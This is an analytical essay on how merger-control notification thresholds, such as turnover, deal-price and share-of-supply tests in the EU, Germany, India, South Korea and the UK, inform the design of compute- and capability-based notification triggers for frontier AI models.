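# What merger control teaches about notification triggers for frontier AI

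## What a notification trigger has to do

A notification trigger is a rule that decides who must report an event to a regulator before the regulator looks at it. Competition authorities have long used such rules to learn of mergers. If the companies are large enough, they have to tell the authority about the deal, usually before they complete it. Since 2023 governments have written similar rules for frontier models, the general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most advanced level. Most of these rules are based on how much computation the developer used to build the model. The main alternative is to base them on what the model can do. Merger authorities have faced a similar choice between measuring the size of companies, which is easy, and measuring the likely harm of a deal, which is closer to what they care about.

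Nearly all triggers are thresholds, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as simple decision rules that compare some quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. For AI, the quantity could describe the developer (its head count), the resources used to build the model (the computation), the model itself (its test scores) or its reach (its number of users).

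### Trigger, review and remedy

The trigger determines only who must report. The regulator then reviews the event and judges whether it will do harm. After that it may order a remedy, which can be a condition, the sale of part of a business or a ban, but most often it orders nothing. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Merger Review* (2025), the merger guidance of a group of mostly wealthy countries, has separate parts for notification, analysis and remedies. A company that meets a trigger has done nothing wrong, and nobody has yet found its deal or its model harmful.

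A company's sales and a count of arithmetic operations do not measure harm, but this is a weak objection to using them as notification triggers, because measuring harm is the job of the review. The objection is stronger when a law attaches other duties directly to the trigger. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model passes a set amount of computation has to notify the European Commission, and also has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. If a trigger in a law of that kind catches a harmless model, the developer has to do much more than file a form.

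Merger control keeps the steps further apart. Two companies plan a deal and check it against the thresholds of each country where they do business. If it meets a mandatory threshold, they file a notification and wait. The OECD recommends that countries with mandatory systems forbid companies to complete the deal while they wait, a rule called a standstill obligation. The authority's staff clear most deals after a short first review, known as phase one. A small minority go on to a long second phase, in which the authority demands much more information and studies the markets in detail. It then clears the deal, accepts a remedy or prohibits the merger, unless the companies have already abandoned it. Where notification is voluntary, the thresholds serve as guidance or limit which deals the authority may review.

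### Training compute and capability tests

During training, an AI model learns by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers as it processes data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one sum or multiplication on numbers with a movable decimal point. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and a little over five weeks to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

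Regulators care about this number because of scaling laws. As training compute rises, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way, and lower error tends to bring greater capability. But compute is only correlated with capability, and the relationship changes as developers find more efficient training methods, so a given level of capability takes less compute than it used to.

A capability test measures a model's abilities directly by scoring it on tasks such as finding security holes in software. A capability trigger would require the developer to report any model that scored above a set level, or that experts judged to be that capable. The result comes late because the model must exist before anyone can test it, and testers must first agree on the tasks and on what score is cause for concern.

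Capability measures are already used in AI safety, but mostly for purposes other than triggering notification. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of the AI developer Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy ties specified capabilities to specified safety measures. Under that policy, capabilities determine what the company must do about a model it already knows about, which is close to a remedy in merger control. Heim and Koessler propose a similar approach for governments, in which compute would serve as a first filter to bring a model to the regulator's notice and capability evaluations would then help settle which safeguards it needs. A regulator that rejects capability tests as a trigger can therefore still use them in the review.

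### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can miss a harmful event or raise a false alarm by catching a harmless one. Suppose 200 events happen in a year, either mergers or newly trained models, and 4 are harmful. A wide trigger, with a low threshold, catches 60 events, including all 4 harmful ones. A narrow trigger, with a high threshold, catches 15, including 2 of the harmful ones.

| | Wide trigger | Narrow trigger |
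|---|---|---|
| Filings | 60 | 15 |
| Harmful events caught | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 56 | 13 |
| Misses | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful share of filings | 7% | 13% |

Harmful cases are about this rare in practice. The International Competition Network (ICN), a body through which competition authorities work out common practice, surveyed 21 of its members for *Setting Notification Thresholds for Merger Review* (2008). At the low end, about 2% of notified deals were problematic, and several countries thought the share should be at least 5%. These percentages leave out deals that were never notified, and they use entry into the second phase of review as a rough stand-in for "problematic".

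The percentage in the last row of the table is misleading as a target. The narrow trigger does twice as well on it but missed half of the harmful events. A regulator who looks only at the filings will see 2 harmful cases in 15, but not the 2 that were never filed, and may think the threshold is well chosen. The ICN's members knew of this danger, and those that set out to reduce the number of filings generally took care not to lose the problematic ones.

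Which trigger is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The Swedish competition authority argued in a 2006 study, which the ICN took up, that a threshold should minimise the total harm from both kinds. Let *c* be the harm from one false alarm and *m* the harm from one miss. The total is 56*c* for the wide trigger and 13*c* + 2*m* for the narrow one. The wide trigger is therefore better when 2*m* > 43*c*, which means a miss does more than 21.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. This comparison leaves out a good deal, including the chance that the review itself fails to spot a harmful case.

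Other parts of the system change both costs. If the form is short and clearance quick, *c* falls and a low threshold does less damage. The ICN cites Canada, Germany and the United States as systems that require little information at the start. If the regulator may also review cases below the threshold, it can still catch some of the misses, so the threshold can safely be higher. In the example, if the regulator found one of the two missed cases by other means, the narrow trigger would cost 13*c* + *m*, and the wide trigger would be better only if a miss cost more than 43 times as much as a false alarm.

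Putting real numbers into the inequality is much harder. The OECD's *Local Nexus and Jurisdictional Thresholds in Merger Control* (2016) reports that good data on the costs and benefits of merger thresholds do not exist. AI regulators are in a worse position because they have no long record of past filings from which to estimate how many models turn out to be harmful.

### Criteria for a good trigger

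Nobody can count in advance the cases a trigger will miss, so lawmakers also need criteria they can apply while drafting. The ICN's *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification & Review Procedures*, which dates from 2002 and was last revised in 2018, sets out such criteria for mergers. California has written a set for AI into its statutes.

For mandatory notification, the ICN recommends clear "bright-line" tests based only on objectively quantifiable criteria, such as sales or assets. A law that uses sales should also specify the territory and period they cover. Companies should normally be able to tell whether they meet the test from information they hold in the ordinary course of business. The deal should also have a material nexus to the country, meaning a significant and direct economic connection, which most countries establish through local sales or assets. The ICN adds that authorities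 should review their thresholds periodically in light of experience.

California's criteria are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53. The section instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers, and subdivision (b) lists what the department must weigh. Three of the items concern the quality of the definition itself:

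- Can a developer determine before it starts to train or deploy a model whether the definition will cover it? Earlier is better.
- How complex is that determination? Simpler is better.
- Can someone other than the developer verify it?

The remaining items are comments from interested parties and similar thresholds used elsewhere, with an instruction to align with a federal definition where doing so fits the law's purposes.

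These three questions closely match three considerations the Newsom working group had set out a few months earlier: determination time, measurability and external verifiability. They match because the bill sought to implement the group's recommendations, as the legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in *SB 53 (Wiener)*. The group argued that a developer cannot apply safeguards to its training data if it learns only after release that the law covers its model, and that implementation stalls when people disagree about how to measure a quantity. To show why verification matters, it pointed to an earlier AI rule in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and hardly any complied. The bill's wording will matter outside California too, because New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but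 Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the design choices that California has to make.

The two lists agree closely, although competition officials wrote one with company accounts in mind and legislators wrote the other for computer chips. Under both, the test should be simple, and a company should be able to tell where it stands without an investigation. California's list puts more emphasis on an early answer. The ICN does not explicitly mention outside verification, but an outsider can check a sales figure from a company's annual accounts. Only the ICN's list includes a local nexus, which is awkward to apply to a model that its developer trains in one place and offers everywhere online.

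Both lists also favour inputs over judgements of effect. The ICN rules out market share and the potential effects of a deal as mandatory triggers, but accepts them at later stages. According to the 2008 report, market share may predict trouble better than sales or assets do, but every agency the researchers interviewed on the point concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefit. The OECD paper explains why. Every pair of merging companies would have to work out its market shares just to learn whether it had to file, when companies usually lack the data and may not be able to tell where the market begins and ends.

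Capability tests have much the same problem. Under a pure capability trigger, every developer would have to test its models to find out whether it had anything to report, even if they were far below the threshold, and someone would first have to decide which tests counted. Heim and Koessler reach the ICN's position in the case of AI. They accept that capability evaluations track risk better than compute does, but reject them as a first filter because they are hard to carry out and come too late.

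The weakest point of a compute trigger is verification. The Newsom working group observed that outsiders may be able to reproduce a developer's test results, whereas checking its training compute may require monitoring the machines. Heim and Koessler argue that cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. That works for developers that rent compute but helps less with those that own their data centres. For them, a capability trigger could be easier to verify, at least once outsiders have access to the model.

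Neither list includes how well the chosen quantity predicts harm. A rule could pass all three of California's tests even if its trigger had no relation to harm. The working group started from the principle that a threshold should match the purpose of the regulation. In comments on the group's report, LawAI, a legal research institute, said the threshold should correlate with the risk or benefit at stake as well as being clear, measurable and verifiable. A trigger therefore has to meet the practical criteria and also keep misses and false alarms tolerable. These demands often conflict, because the quantities that are easiest to measure are seldom the ones most closely related to the harm.

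A footnote to the ICN's nexus rule contains an early sign of that strain. It notes that some countries were examining expensive takeovers of companies with few or no local sales, which a sales test would miss however much they mattered for competition. Some of those countries were already adding thresholds to catch them. The ICN thought it premature to change its advice.

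## How turnover thresholds missed important deals

Turnover, a company's sales revenue over a year, meets the practical criteria for a trigger better than almost any other measure. Auditors check the figure, so there is little to dispute, and the OECD reports that most jurisdictions consider domestic turnover clear, objective and easy to use.

The European Union has not changed its turnover thresholds for merger notification since 1998. As the European Commission's *Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects of EU merger control* (2021) explains, companies must notify a deal if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test requires €2.5 billion worldwide, €100 million in the EU for each of at least two companies, and minimum sales in at least three member states. Neither test applies if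 every company involved earns more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same country, since the deal is then mainly a national matter. Companies are still sometimes unsure whether a deal must be notified to the Commission. Between 2014 and 2020 they asked it 484 times whether a deal fell under its jurisdiction, about once for every five notifications.

### Past sales and future rivals

Turnover tests use figures from the last completed financial year, but a merger does its harm in the years that follow. Past turnover is a good guide to an established manufacturer's future sales, but it can greatly understate what a young company will become. Digital services often spend years gaining users before they try to earn money from them, and a company developing a new drug may have nothing to sell until a medicines regulator approves it. A buyer may still pay a high price for either because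 of its potential.

Turnover thresholds also count a company's total sales, not its sales in the market where the two companies compete. The European Commission found several deals that threatened competition although one of the companies had little or no turnover in the market concerned, often because its product was still in development. Examples include the mergers of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, and of Bayer with Monsanto. The Commission could examine these overlaps only because the companies' sales of other products took them over the thresholds. If a start-up with no other products had owned the same research, the deal would have fallen below them.

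A compute trigger is less backward-looking than a turnover threshold, because a developer uses the compute before the model exists, but it can still miss a capable model built with modest compute.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp made this weakness famous. The companies agreed on a price of $19 billion in February 2014. By October the deal was worth about $22 billion, and Facebook had to disclose WhatsApp's accounts. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook $22 Billion WhatsApp Deal Buys $10 Million in Sales* (2014), WhatsApp had revenue of $10.2 million in 2013 and lost $138.1 million. It had 400 million active users at the end of that year, so Facebook paid $55 per user for a company with annual revenue of less than 3 cents per user. Even the original price was more than 1,800 times WhatsApp's annual sales.

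At 2013 exchange rates, $10.2 million was a little under €8 million. The table compares this with the turnover that the smaller company in a two-company deal needed to meet the turnover thresholds.

| Test in 2014 | Needed by the smaller company | WhatsApp in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, main test | Over €250 million in the EU | Under €8 million worldwide |
| EU, alternative test | Over €100 million in the EU | Under €8 million worldwide |
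| Germany | Over €5 million in Germany | No more than €5 million in Germany |

The EU rule requires "at least two" companies to meet its turnover threshold. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp involved only two, so both had to qualify, and WhatsApp's turnover was too small. The German rule missed the deal for the same reason. The antitrust lawyer Stauber (2018), in *New Rules for Mergers in the Digital Economy in Germany*, notes that Facebook met the other two German requirements, a combined worldwide turnover above €500 million and one company with more than €25 million in Germany. Germany also exempted deals in which one company had worldwide turnover below €10 million, so the deal would have escaped review even if all of WhatsApp's sales had been in Germany.

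More recent accounts would not have brought WhatsApp up to the EU's €250 million turnover requirement. According to *Guess what?* (Mangalindan, 2014), WhatsApp took in nearly $16 million in the first half of 2014, more than in all of 2013. Lowering the requirement enough to catch WhatsApp would not have been practical either. The EU would have had to cut it by about 97%, and would then have received notifications from a great many small businesses with no special importance for competition.

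The European Commission did review the deal, though accounts of the case often leave this out. EU law allows merging companies to ask the Commission to take over a case that would otherwise need notification in at least three member states. The deal qualified because Cyprus, Spain and the United Kingdom, then still a member, all had jurisdiction under their national rules. Facebook made the request in May 2014 and notified the deal on 29 August. The Commission cleared it without conditions on 3 October, at the end of phase one. According to the blog post *The European Commission unconditionally clears the Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2015), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also cleared the deal but required the companies to keep to WhatsApp's privacy policy.

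The Commission gave its reasons in a press release, *Mergers* (2014). It accepted that messaging apps become more valuable to each user as others join, and that these network effects can protect a popular service from newcomers. But it found that the market was growing fast, a new app was fairly easy to launch, and many people used several apps on the same phone. It also found that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger were not close competitors. In online advertising, it expected enough alternatives to remain even if Facebook began to use WhatsApp's data to target advertisements. It treated privacy itself as outside EU competition law.

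The European Commission (2017) fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during the WhatsApp merger review about whether it could automatically match the accounts of people who used both services. The Commission let the clearance stand. During the review, it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had still found no reason to object.

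The Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, so anyone who thinks the deal should not have gone ahead is criticising that review. A wider trigger would have sent the same deal to the same officials, with the same misleading answers from Facebook. The trigger's narrower fault was that the Commission could review the deal only because it met the thresholds of three national laws and Facebook requested the review. The authority in Germany, the EU's largest economy, had no power to examine it.

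The photo-sharing app Instagram had no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, but the British and American authorities both examined the deal and cleared it. The FTC later sued to undo the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases and lost in November 2025. It had known about both deals before they closed.

In a 2019 report for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the consultancy Lear examined this kind of failure by reviewing digital mergers that the British authorities had cleared, including Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze. It found gaps in how officials had judged the young companies' prospects of becoming serious rivals. Lear also counted nearly 300 purchases by Amazon, Facebook and Google between 2008 and 2018, and in about 60% of them the company they bought was no more than four years old. Such companies have little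 history from which to judge their future, which is a problem for reviewers as well as for turnover thresholds. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it was notified of a model, found nothing wrong and later saw it cause harm, and lowering the compute threshold would not prevent a repeat.

### How many harmful deals went unseen

Researchers have found it much easier to study harmful deals and unreported deals separately than together.

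The best evidence of harm comes from medicines. Suppose a small company is developing a drug that would cost 50 to finish and then earn 100, so the project is worth 50 to its owners. Of that 100, 70 would be taken from sales of a similar drug made by an established company. If the established company owned the project, finishing it would cost 50 and add only 30 in sales, so it would drop the drug. It would still gain from buying the project at any price between 50 and 70, because shelving it protects 70 of existing sales. The small company's owners would also gain from the sale, but patients would lose a treatment and the lower prices that competition might have brought.

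In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020) looked for this pattern in the pharmaceutical industry, using drug development records from 1989 to 2010 that show whether a project continued after a new owner took over. When the buyer already had an overlapping product, the rate at which projects moved forward fell by 23.4%. The effect appeared mainly in markets with little existing or expected competition, where an established company has most to protect. The researchers rejected the explanation that buyers were simply dropping weaker projects. They estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions, or about 50 a year, were "killer acquisitions". In the journal version (2021), they describe these estimates as conservative.

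That percentage is a share of all the acquisitions in the sample, including any that the companies reported, so it does not measure the share of deals that regulators missed. The study also does not directly test turnover thresholds, because the United States bases its trigger chiefly on the size of the deal. It is relevant to notification because it also found that killer acquisitions cluster just below the American reporting threshold.

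The FTC collected unreported deals without trying to determine which were harmful. In February 2020 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to hand over details of acquisitions they had completed from 2010 to 2019 without filing a notification under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the American merger notification law. The resulting study, *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021), concentrated on 616 deals worth at least $1 million each, an average of about 12 a year per company. That number leaves out patent purchases and deals made to hire a company's staff, as the National Law Review reported.

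Of the 616 deals, 94 were above the size at which companies normally have to file, according to Axios' *FTC releases findings on how Big Tech eats little tech* (2021). The other 522 were too small to require notification. The five companies did not necessarily break the law by not filing for the 94 larger deals. In 2021 the law required notification of deals above $92 million, but those up to $368 million had to be notified only if the companies' own sales or assets were also large enough. There were also several exemptions, including one for foreign companies with too little revenue from the United States. Low sales could therefore exclude a deal from notification in the United States, even though the main test there is price.

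*Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Regarding Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions* (Slaughter, 2021) presents the study as a step towards solving the general problem that the FTC does not always know about the deals it should. The study supports that claim, but it does not show how many of the 616 deals harmed competition, because the FTC did not assess them individually. Outsiders cannot assess them either, because the FTC published only anonymous totals to protect the companies' confidential information. The FTC needed compulsory orders to find out about deals below the threshold. An AI regulator that wants to know what its own trigger misses may need a similar power to demand information from developers that never had to notify it.

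### The case that the gap is small

The Commission tried to put the two halves together for Europe. For its 2021 evaluation it searched a financial database for deals worth more than €1 billion from 2015 to 2019 and found over 3,500. In each year it had reviewed only 10% to 13% of them, but many had no connection to Europe. Its staff then examined 744 in more depth, picking those in the digital and pharmaceutical sectors and those in which the price was more than five times the company's sales. The numbers fell quickly:

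| | Deals |
|---|---|
| Examined in depth | 744 |
| With a European link and effects in more than one country | 191 |
| Of those, with noticeable overlaps or other commercial links between the companies | 87 |

The European Commission said the 87 deals might have merited a review, but warned that most of them may not have been harmful or even important. National authorities had reviewed or could have reviewed about half of the 191 deals, and no authority in the EU had required a remedy. Only one deal had raised concerns elsewhere: the medical device maker Stryker's purchase of Wright Medical, for which the British and American authorities required remedies.

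Since the early 2000s, the Commission has found competition problems in about 5% to 8% of the mergers notified to it each year. If the 87 deals were typical of notified mergers, roughly 4 to 7 of them would have been problematic, or about one a year. The share may well have been higher, because many notified mergers involve no overlap between the companies' businesses. The Commission also listed 31 significant digital and pharmaceutical deals that fell below its thresholds but reached it through referrals, and 9 of these led to an in-depth investigation or an intervention. At that rate, about 25 of the 87 would have needed the same attention. This is probably too high, since authorities and companies tend to refer the cases that most need a European review, and the Commission picked the 31 because they involved major companies. Even 25 deals in five years is few compared with the 300 to 400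 notifications the Commission receives each year, although one of them could matter more than hundreds of routine mergers.

When the Commission consulted on this in 2016 and 2017, 61 of 98 respondents thought the turnover thresholds left no gap or no significant one, and only 3 of the 15 national competition authorities that replied were sure there was a gap. Many respondents were companies, trade associations or law firms, which have an interest in fewer notifications, and the Commission acknowledged that small companies, consumers and academics were underrepresented. The authorities' answers carry more weight, since a wider trigger would bring them or the Commission more cases.

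Sceptics can also point out that people have rarely named a deal that escaped notification and then proved harmful. One clear example is Bazaarvoice's purchase of PowerReviews, a rival supplier of customer-review software. The deal was too small to require a filing, and the US Department of Justice successfully challenged it after it had closed. The Commission's list of deals it would have liked to examine includes Facebook's purchase of the animated-image library Giphy and Amazon's purchase of the doorbell maker Ring, but it claimed only that these could have warranted a review.

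The shortage of proven cases is weaker evidence than it seems that the thresholds missed few important deals. Companies hold most of the information needed to judge a merger, and the Commission gets it only during a review, so its staff had to judge the 744 deals from public sources. If a buyer shelves a product before launch, customers never learn what they lost, and in most industries researchers have no equivalent of the drug development record that would let them find out. The true number of misses could therefore be much higher than the known number.

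In its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects* (2021), the European Commission judged that turnover thresholds, combined with referrals, had "generally proved effective" in catching significant deals. It also accepted that some deals with effects across Europe, especially purchases of innovative companies and emerging competitors, had escaped review by both the Commission and every member state.

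Most critics proposed a threshold based on the price of the deal as a remedy, but price is an imperfect guide to a deal's importance for competition. Many expensive deals turned out to matter little, while some that deserved attention were fairly cheap. Nearly half of the 31 referred deals cost less than €1 billion, and from 2015 to 2019 Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft together made only six purchases above that amount. A price test would easily have caught the WhatsApp deal, but at $19 billion that deal was unusually expensive.

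## What merger regimes added to turnover

In 2017 Germany and Austria responded to Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp by adding a transaction value threshold to their merger laws, so companies must report an expensive deal even if the target has few or no sales. South Korea followed in 2021 and India in 2024. The United Kingdom already had a test based on share of supply, and in 2025 it added another for purchases by large companies. The EU requires the biggest digital platforms to report all their digital acquisitions.

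| Regime | In force | Trigger | Required link to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2017 | Price above €400 million | Target has substantial operations in Germany |
| Austria | 2017 | Price above €200 million | Target has significant activity in Austria |
| South Korea | 2021 | Price of at least 600 billion won (about $500 million at the time) | 1 million customers or users a month in Korea, or a Korean research budget of 30 billion won a year |
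| India | 2024 | Price above 20 billion rupees (about $240 million) | At least 10% of the target's users or business is in India |
| UK share-of-supply test | 2003, revised 2025 | Combined share of at least 25%, which the deal increases | The share is of supply in the UK |
| UK hybrid test | 2025 | One company has a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million | The other company has some UK link |
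| EU Digital Markets Act, Article 14 | 2023 | Any digital acquisition by a designated platform | None for the target |

### Germany and Austria

The German test requires companies to notify a deal if the price is above €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany, provided they also meet three turnover conditions. Their combined worldwide turnover must be above €500 million, and one of them must have more than €50 million in Germany. The target must have too little German turnover to meet the ordinary test, which since 2021 has meant no more than €17.5 million. Austria's test works in much the same way. Both tests depend on the buyer's size, so a company with little revenue can pay any price for a start-up without having to notify under either.

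The condition about substantial operations is needed because a purchase price does not show where the target operates. Without it, the test would cover a multinational with large German sales that paid €500 million for a Californian start-up with no users, staff or plans in Germany. A turnover threshold does not have this problem, since it counts sales in a particular country.

German officials assess the target's operations by whatever its industry normally uses to measure activity, rather than by sales, because the new test was created for targets with low sales. For a digital service, that may be its monthly active users or unique visitors in Germany. For a drug developer, research in Germany aimed at a future product can be enough, even if the company has no customers yet. The German and Austrian authorities published joint guidance on these measures in 2018 and revised it in 2022.

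Linklaters' *No "killer acquisitions" in sight (yet)* reports early results from 2017 to about January 2021, when the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, handled 60 cases under the test. In 34 of them the companies asked informally whether they had to file, and the authority told 29 that they did not, mostly because the target had too little connection with Germany. Companies formally notified 31 deals. The authority cleared 19, the companies withdrew 10, including 6 that turned out to lack a local nexus, and 2 were still pending. The authority opened no in-depth investigations and said it had found no killer acquisitions.

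Almost half of the cases concerned medicines and only four concerned technology, although a messaging app had inspired the rule. Seven concerned large properties that did not yet earn rent. A new building, like a promising start-up, can have a high price and no turnover, so a price test does not distinguish them.

The lack of harmful deals among 31 filings is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. Cost estimates in the German federal government's 2026 bill to amend its competition act (*Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen*) imply that about 10 of the roughly 875 deals notified each year go to an in-depth investigation. At that rate, the expected number of in-depth investigations from 31 filings is about 0.35. Even if one in twenty of the deals caught by price deserved an in-depth investigation, there would be a 20% chance of finding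 none among 31.

The Bundeskartellamt wanted to keep the test anyway. It argued that the prospect of a review makes companies think harder about buying a rival in order to shut it down. That may be true, but it is very hard to check because deals that nobody attempted leave no record.

About 30 deals a year now need notification only because of their price, compared with about nine formal filings a year in the early period. One likely reason for the increase is that in 2021 Germany raised the turnover the smaller company needs to meet the ordinary test from €5 million to €17.5 million, which left more deals covered only by the price test. These price-only notifications are still less than 4% of all German filings.

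Austria's price test caught a deal that needed a remedy. Facebook bought Giphy in 2020 for a reported $400 million (about €370 million). The cartel court fined Facebook €9.6 million for not notifying the Austrian authority, and in 2022 it allowed the deal only on conditions that included access to Giphy's library for rival services. The price was too low for the German test. According to JD Supra's *Competition Law Developments in Germany*, the Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said in 2024 that his office wanted to lower the German figure to €300 million, which the Giphy price would have exceeded.

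### The dispute over Meta and Kustomer

Most of the trouble in Germany has been over the words "substantial operations". In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to buy Kustomer, an American company whose online software helps businesses handle customer enquiries. Kustomer had few business customers in Germany and earned little from them. But its software handled data about those businesses' own customers, many of whom lived in Germany.

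In December 2021 the Bundeskartellamt formally declared that the companies had to notify the deal. They did so under protest the following month. The European Commission, which had taken over the case at Austria's request, approved the deal with conditions in January 2022, and the Bundeskartellamt raised no objection in February. It then charged the companies a fee of €25,000. Meta challenged both the declaration and the fee in court, and the litigation was still going on three years after the deal closed.

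The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf cancelled the fee in 2022. It reasoned that Kustomer served only businesses, so only its business customers in Germany counted, and their share of its sales was too small to be substantial. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) reversed this in *Meta/Kustomer* in June 2025. The ruling was the court's first on the scope of the price test, according to Clifford Chance's *German Federal Court of Justice Broadens "Substantial Operations in Germany" Test* (2025).

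The judges reasoned that Parliament had introduced the price test to catch promising companies with low sales, so measuring their operations by sales would make little sense. They asked instead whether the target's current activities connected it to Germany in a way that could make the merger a danger to competition there. Handling data about consumers in Germany could be such a connection, because access to data can strengthen a company's position in digital markets. The possible effect on competition had to be noticeable, but this low threshold excluded only marginal activity.

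Meta objected that this confused the duty to notify with the question of whether the deal was harmful. The judges rejected the objection, but it has some merit. Companies now have to consider a deal's possible effects on competition to find out whether they must file, which the ICN's preference for bright-line tests is meant to prevent. The judges accepted that companies must normally be able to work out their duty without great difficulty, but thought they could, because a buyer considers the target's potential anyway. They also observed that parliament had chosen not to set objective, quantifiable criteria for domestic operations. However, a buyer can know roughly what a company is worth without knowing how much of that value depends on Germany.

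Lawyers have read the ruling differently. Clifford Chance concluded that handling German users' data can count even when a company does it for customers outside Germany. Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog post *Germany's 12th GWB Amendment* (2026) argues that the judges deliberately left open the case of a company with no German business customers. When the judges applied the test to Kustomer, they referred to its business customers in Germany, which seems to fit the more cautious reading.

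The Düsseldorf court had also narrowed the price test in February 2025. In cases about the software company Adobe, it reasoned that the test should not apply in mature markets, where the target already has significant sales.

### The German reform of 2026

The German government's August 2026 bill would keep the price test at €400 million and extend it to targets that will probably have substantial operations in Germany in the future. The test would usually look two years ahead, and three to five years at most. Companies could no longer argue that it applies only when turnover is a poor guide. The bill would also raise all three turnover thresholds, which the government expects to reduce filings by 13% to 14%.

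The government cited two AI deals that it said the Bundeskartellamt could not examine: Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and its deal with Inflection, a smaller AI company most of whose staff Microsoft hired in 2024. The price test requires current operations in Germany, and the targets had too few at the time. The law firm A&O Shearman expects the change to make AI partnerships easier to examine. Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, had suggested removing the domestic condition or at least counting future activity, and the government chose the latter.

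Critics think the new wording will make the test even harder to apply. The Wolters Kluwer post points out that the draft sets no minimum figure for future activity, and that companies often change their plans. It is unclear, for example, whether a slide about possible expansion in Europe should be enough. BDI, the main federation of German industry, also complained of new uncertainties in *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* (2026). The government answers that a merely theoretical entry into the German market will not count, and that the Bundeskartellamt will publish further guidance by the end of July 2027.

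The bill also reduces the work caused by false alarms. Companies caught by the price test could send a short notice, and the Bundeskartellamt would have two weeks to ask for a full notification. If it did not, the deal would be cleared automatically. The ministry's June draft made the short notice compulsory, but the August bill makes it optional. The Bundesregierung expects the price test to catch 32 deals a year after the change, two more than now, and the Bundeskartellamt to ask for a full notification for only about two of them.

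The government therefore expects about 94% of the deals caught by the test to be false alarms. This is reasonable if the short notice really is short. But the forecast covers only filings, not informal enquiries. In the early years companies made slightly more informal enquiries than formal notifications, and a condition about the future will probably lead to more enquiries. Experts disagreed about the bill at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, according to *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* (Jeglinski, 2026) on the Bundestag's website.

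### India and South Korea

India and South Korea also combine a price with a local condition, but both wrote the condition in numbers.

India's price test took effect in September 2024. It applies to deals worth more than 20 billion rupees, including deferred payments and payments under side agreements. The target must also have substantial business operations in India. A digital service meets this condition if at least 10% of its users worldwide are in India. Other companies meet it if India accounts for at least 10% of their turnover, or of the value of goods sold through them, and the Indian amount exceeds 5 billion rupees. Unlike Germany, India therefore allows sales to establish the local link.

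Since the end of 2021, South Korea's test has applied when a company with assets or turnover of at least 300 billion won pays at least 600 billion won for one too small for the ordinary size test. The target must have supplied at least a million people a month in Korea at some point in the previous three years, or have used research facilities or staff there with an annual budget of at least 30 billion won. The research criterion covers companies with no customers yet, such as drug developers.

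Companies can check these conditions against their own records without needing a court to interpret them. But each number misses important cases. India measures a digital service's users as a share of its worldwide total. A service with 2 billion users, 150 million of them in India, falls short at 7.5%, while one with 100,000 users qualifies if 10,000 are in India. Korea's absolute number avoids this problem, but a company that sells essential software to a few dozen chip factories will never have a million customers. Neither rule covers a company that is about to enter the country.

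### The United Kingdom

The UK's share-of-supply test comes closer to measuring competition than turnover or price does. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may review a deal if the two companies together supply or buy at least a quarter of some category of goods or services in the UK, or in a substantial part of it, and the deal increases their share. The CMA chooses the category, which does not have to be a market in the economist's sense, and can also choose how to measure the share, for example by value, quantity or number of workers.

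This flexibility lets the CMA examine companies with almost no British sales. In 2019 it reviewed the Swiss drug company Roche's purchase of Spark, an American gene therapy developer. Spark's treatment for haemophilia A was still in trials. The CMA counted the British staff and the patents that the companies devoted to such treatments, found that the test applied, and cleared the deal. To apply the test in another case, it relied on services that Farelogix, an American supplier of airline software, provided in connection with a single airline, British Airways. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears challenges to the CMA's decisions, accepted this in 2021.

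The test has also led to findings of harm to competition. The CMA used it to review Facebook's purchase of Giphy and ordered Facebook to sell the company. The test also let the CMA review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which the German authority lacked jurisdiction to review. The CMA cleared that deal in 2024.

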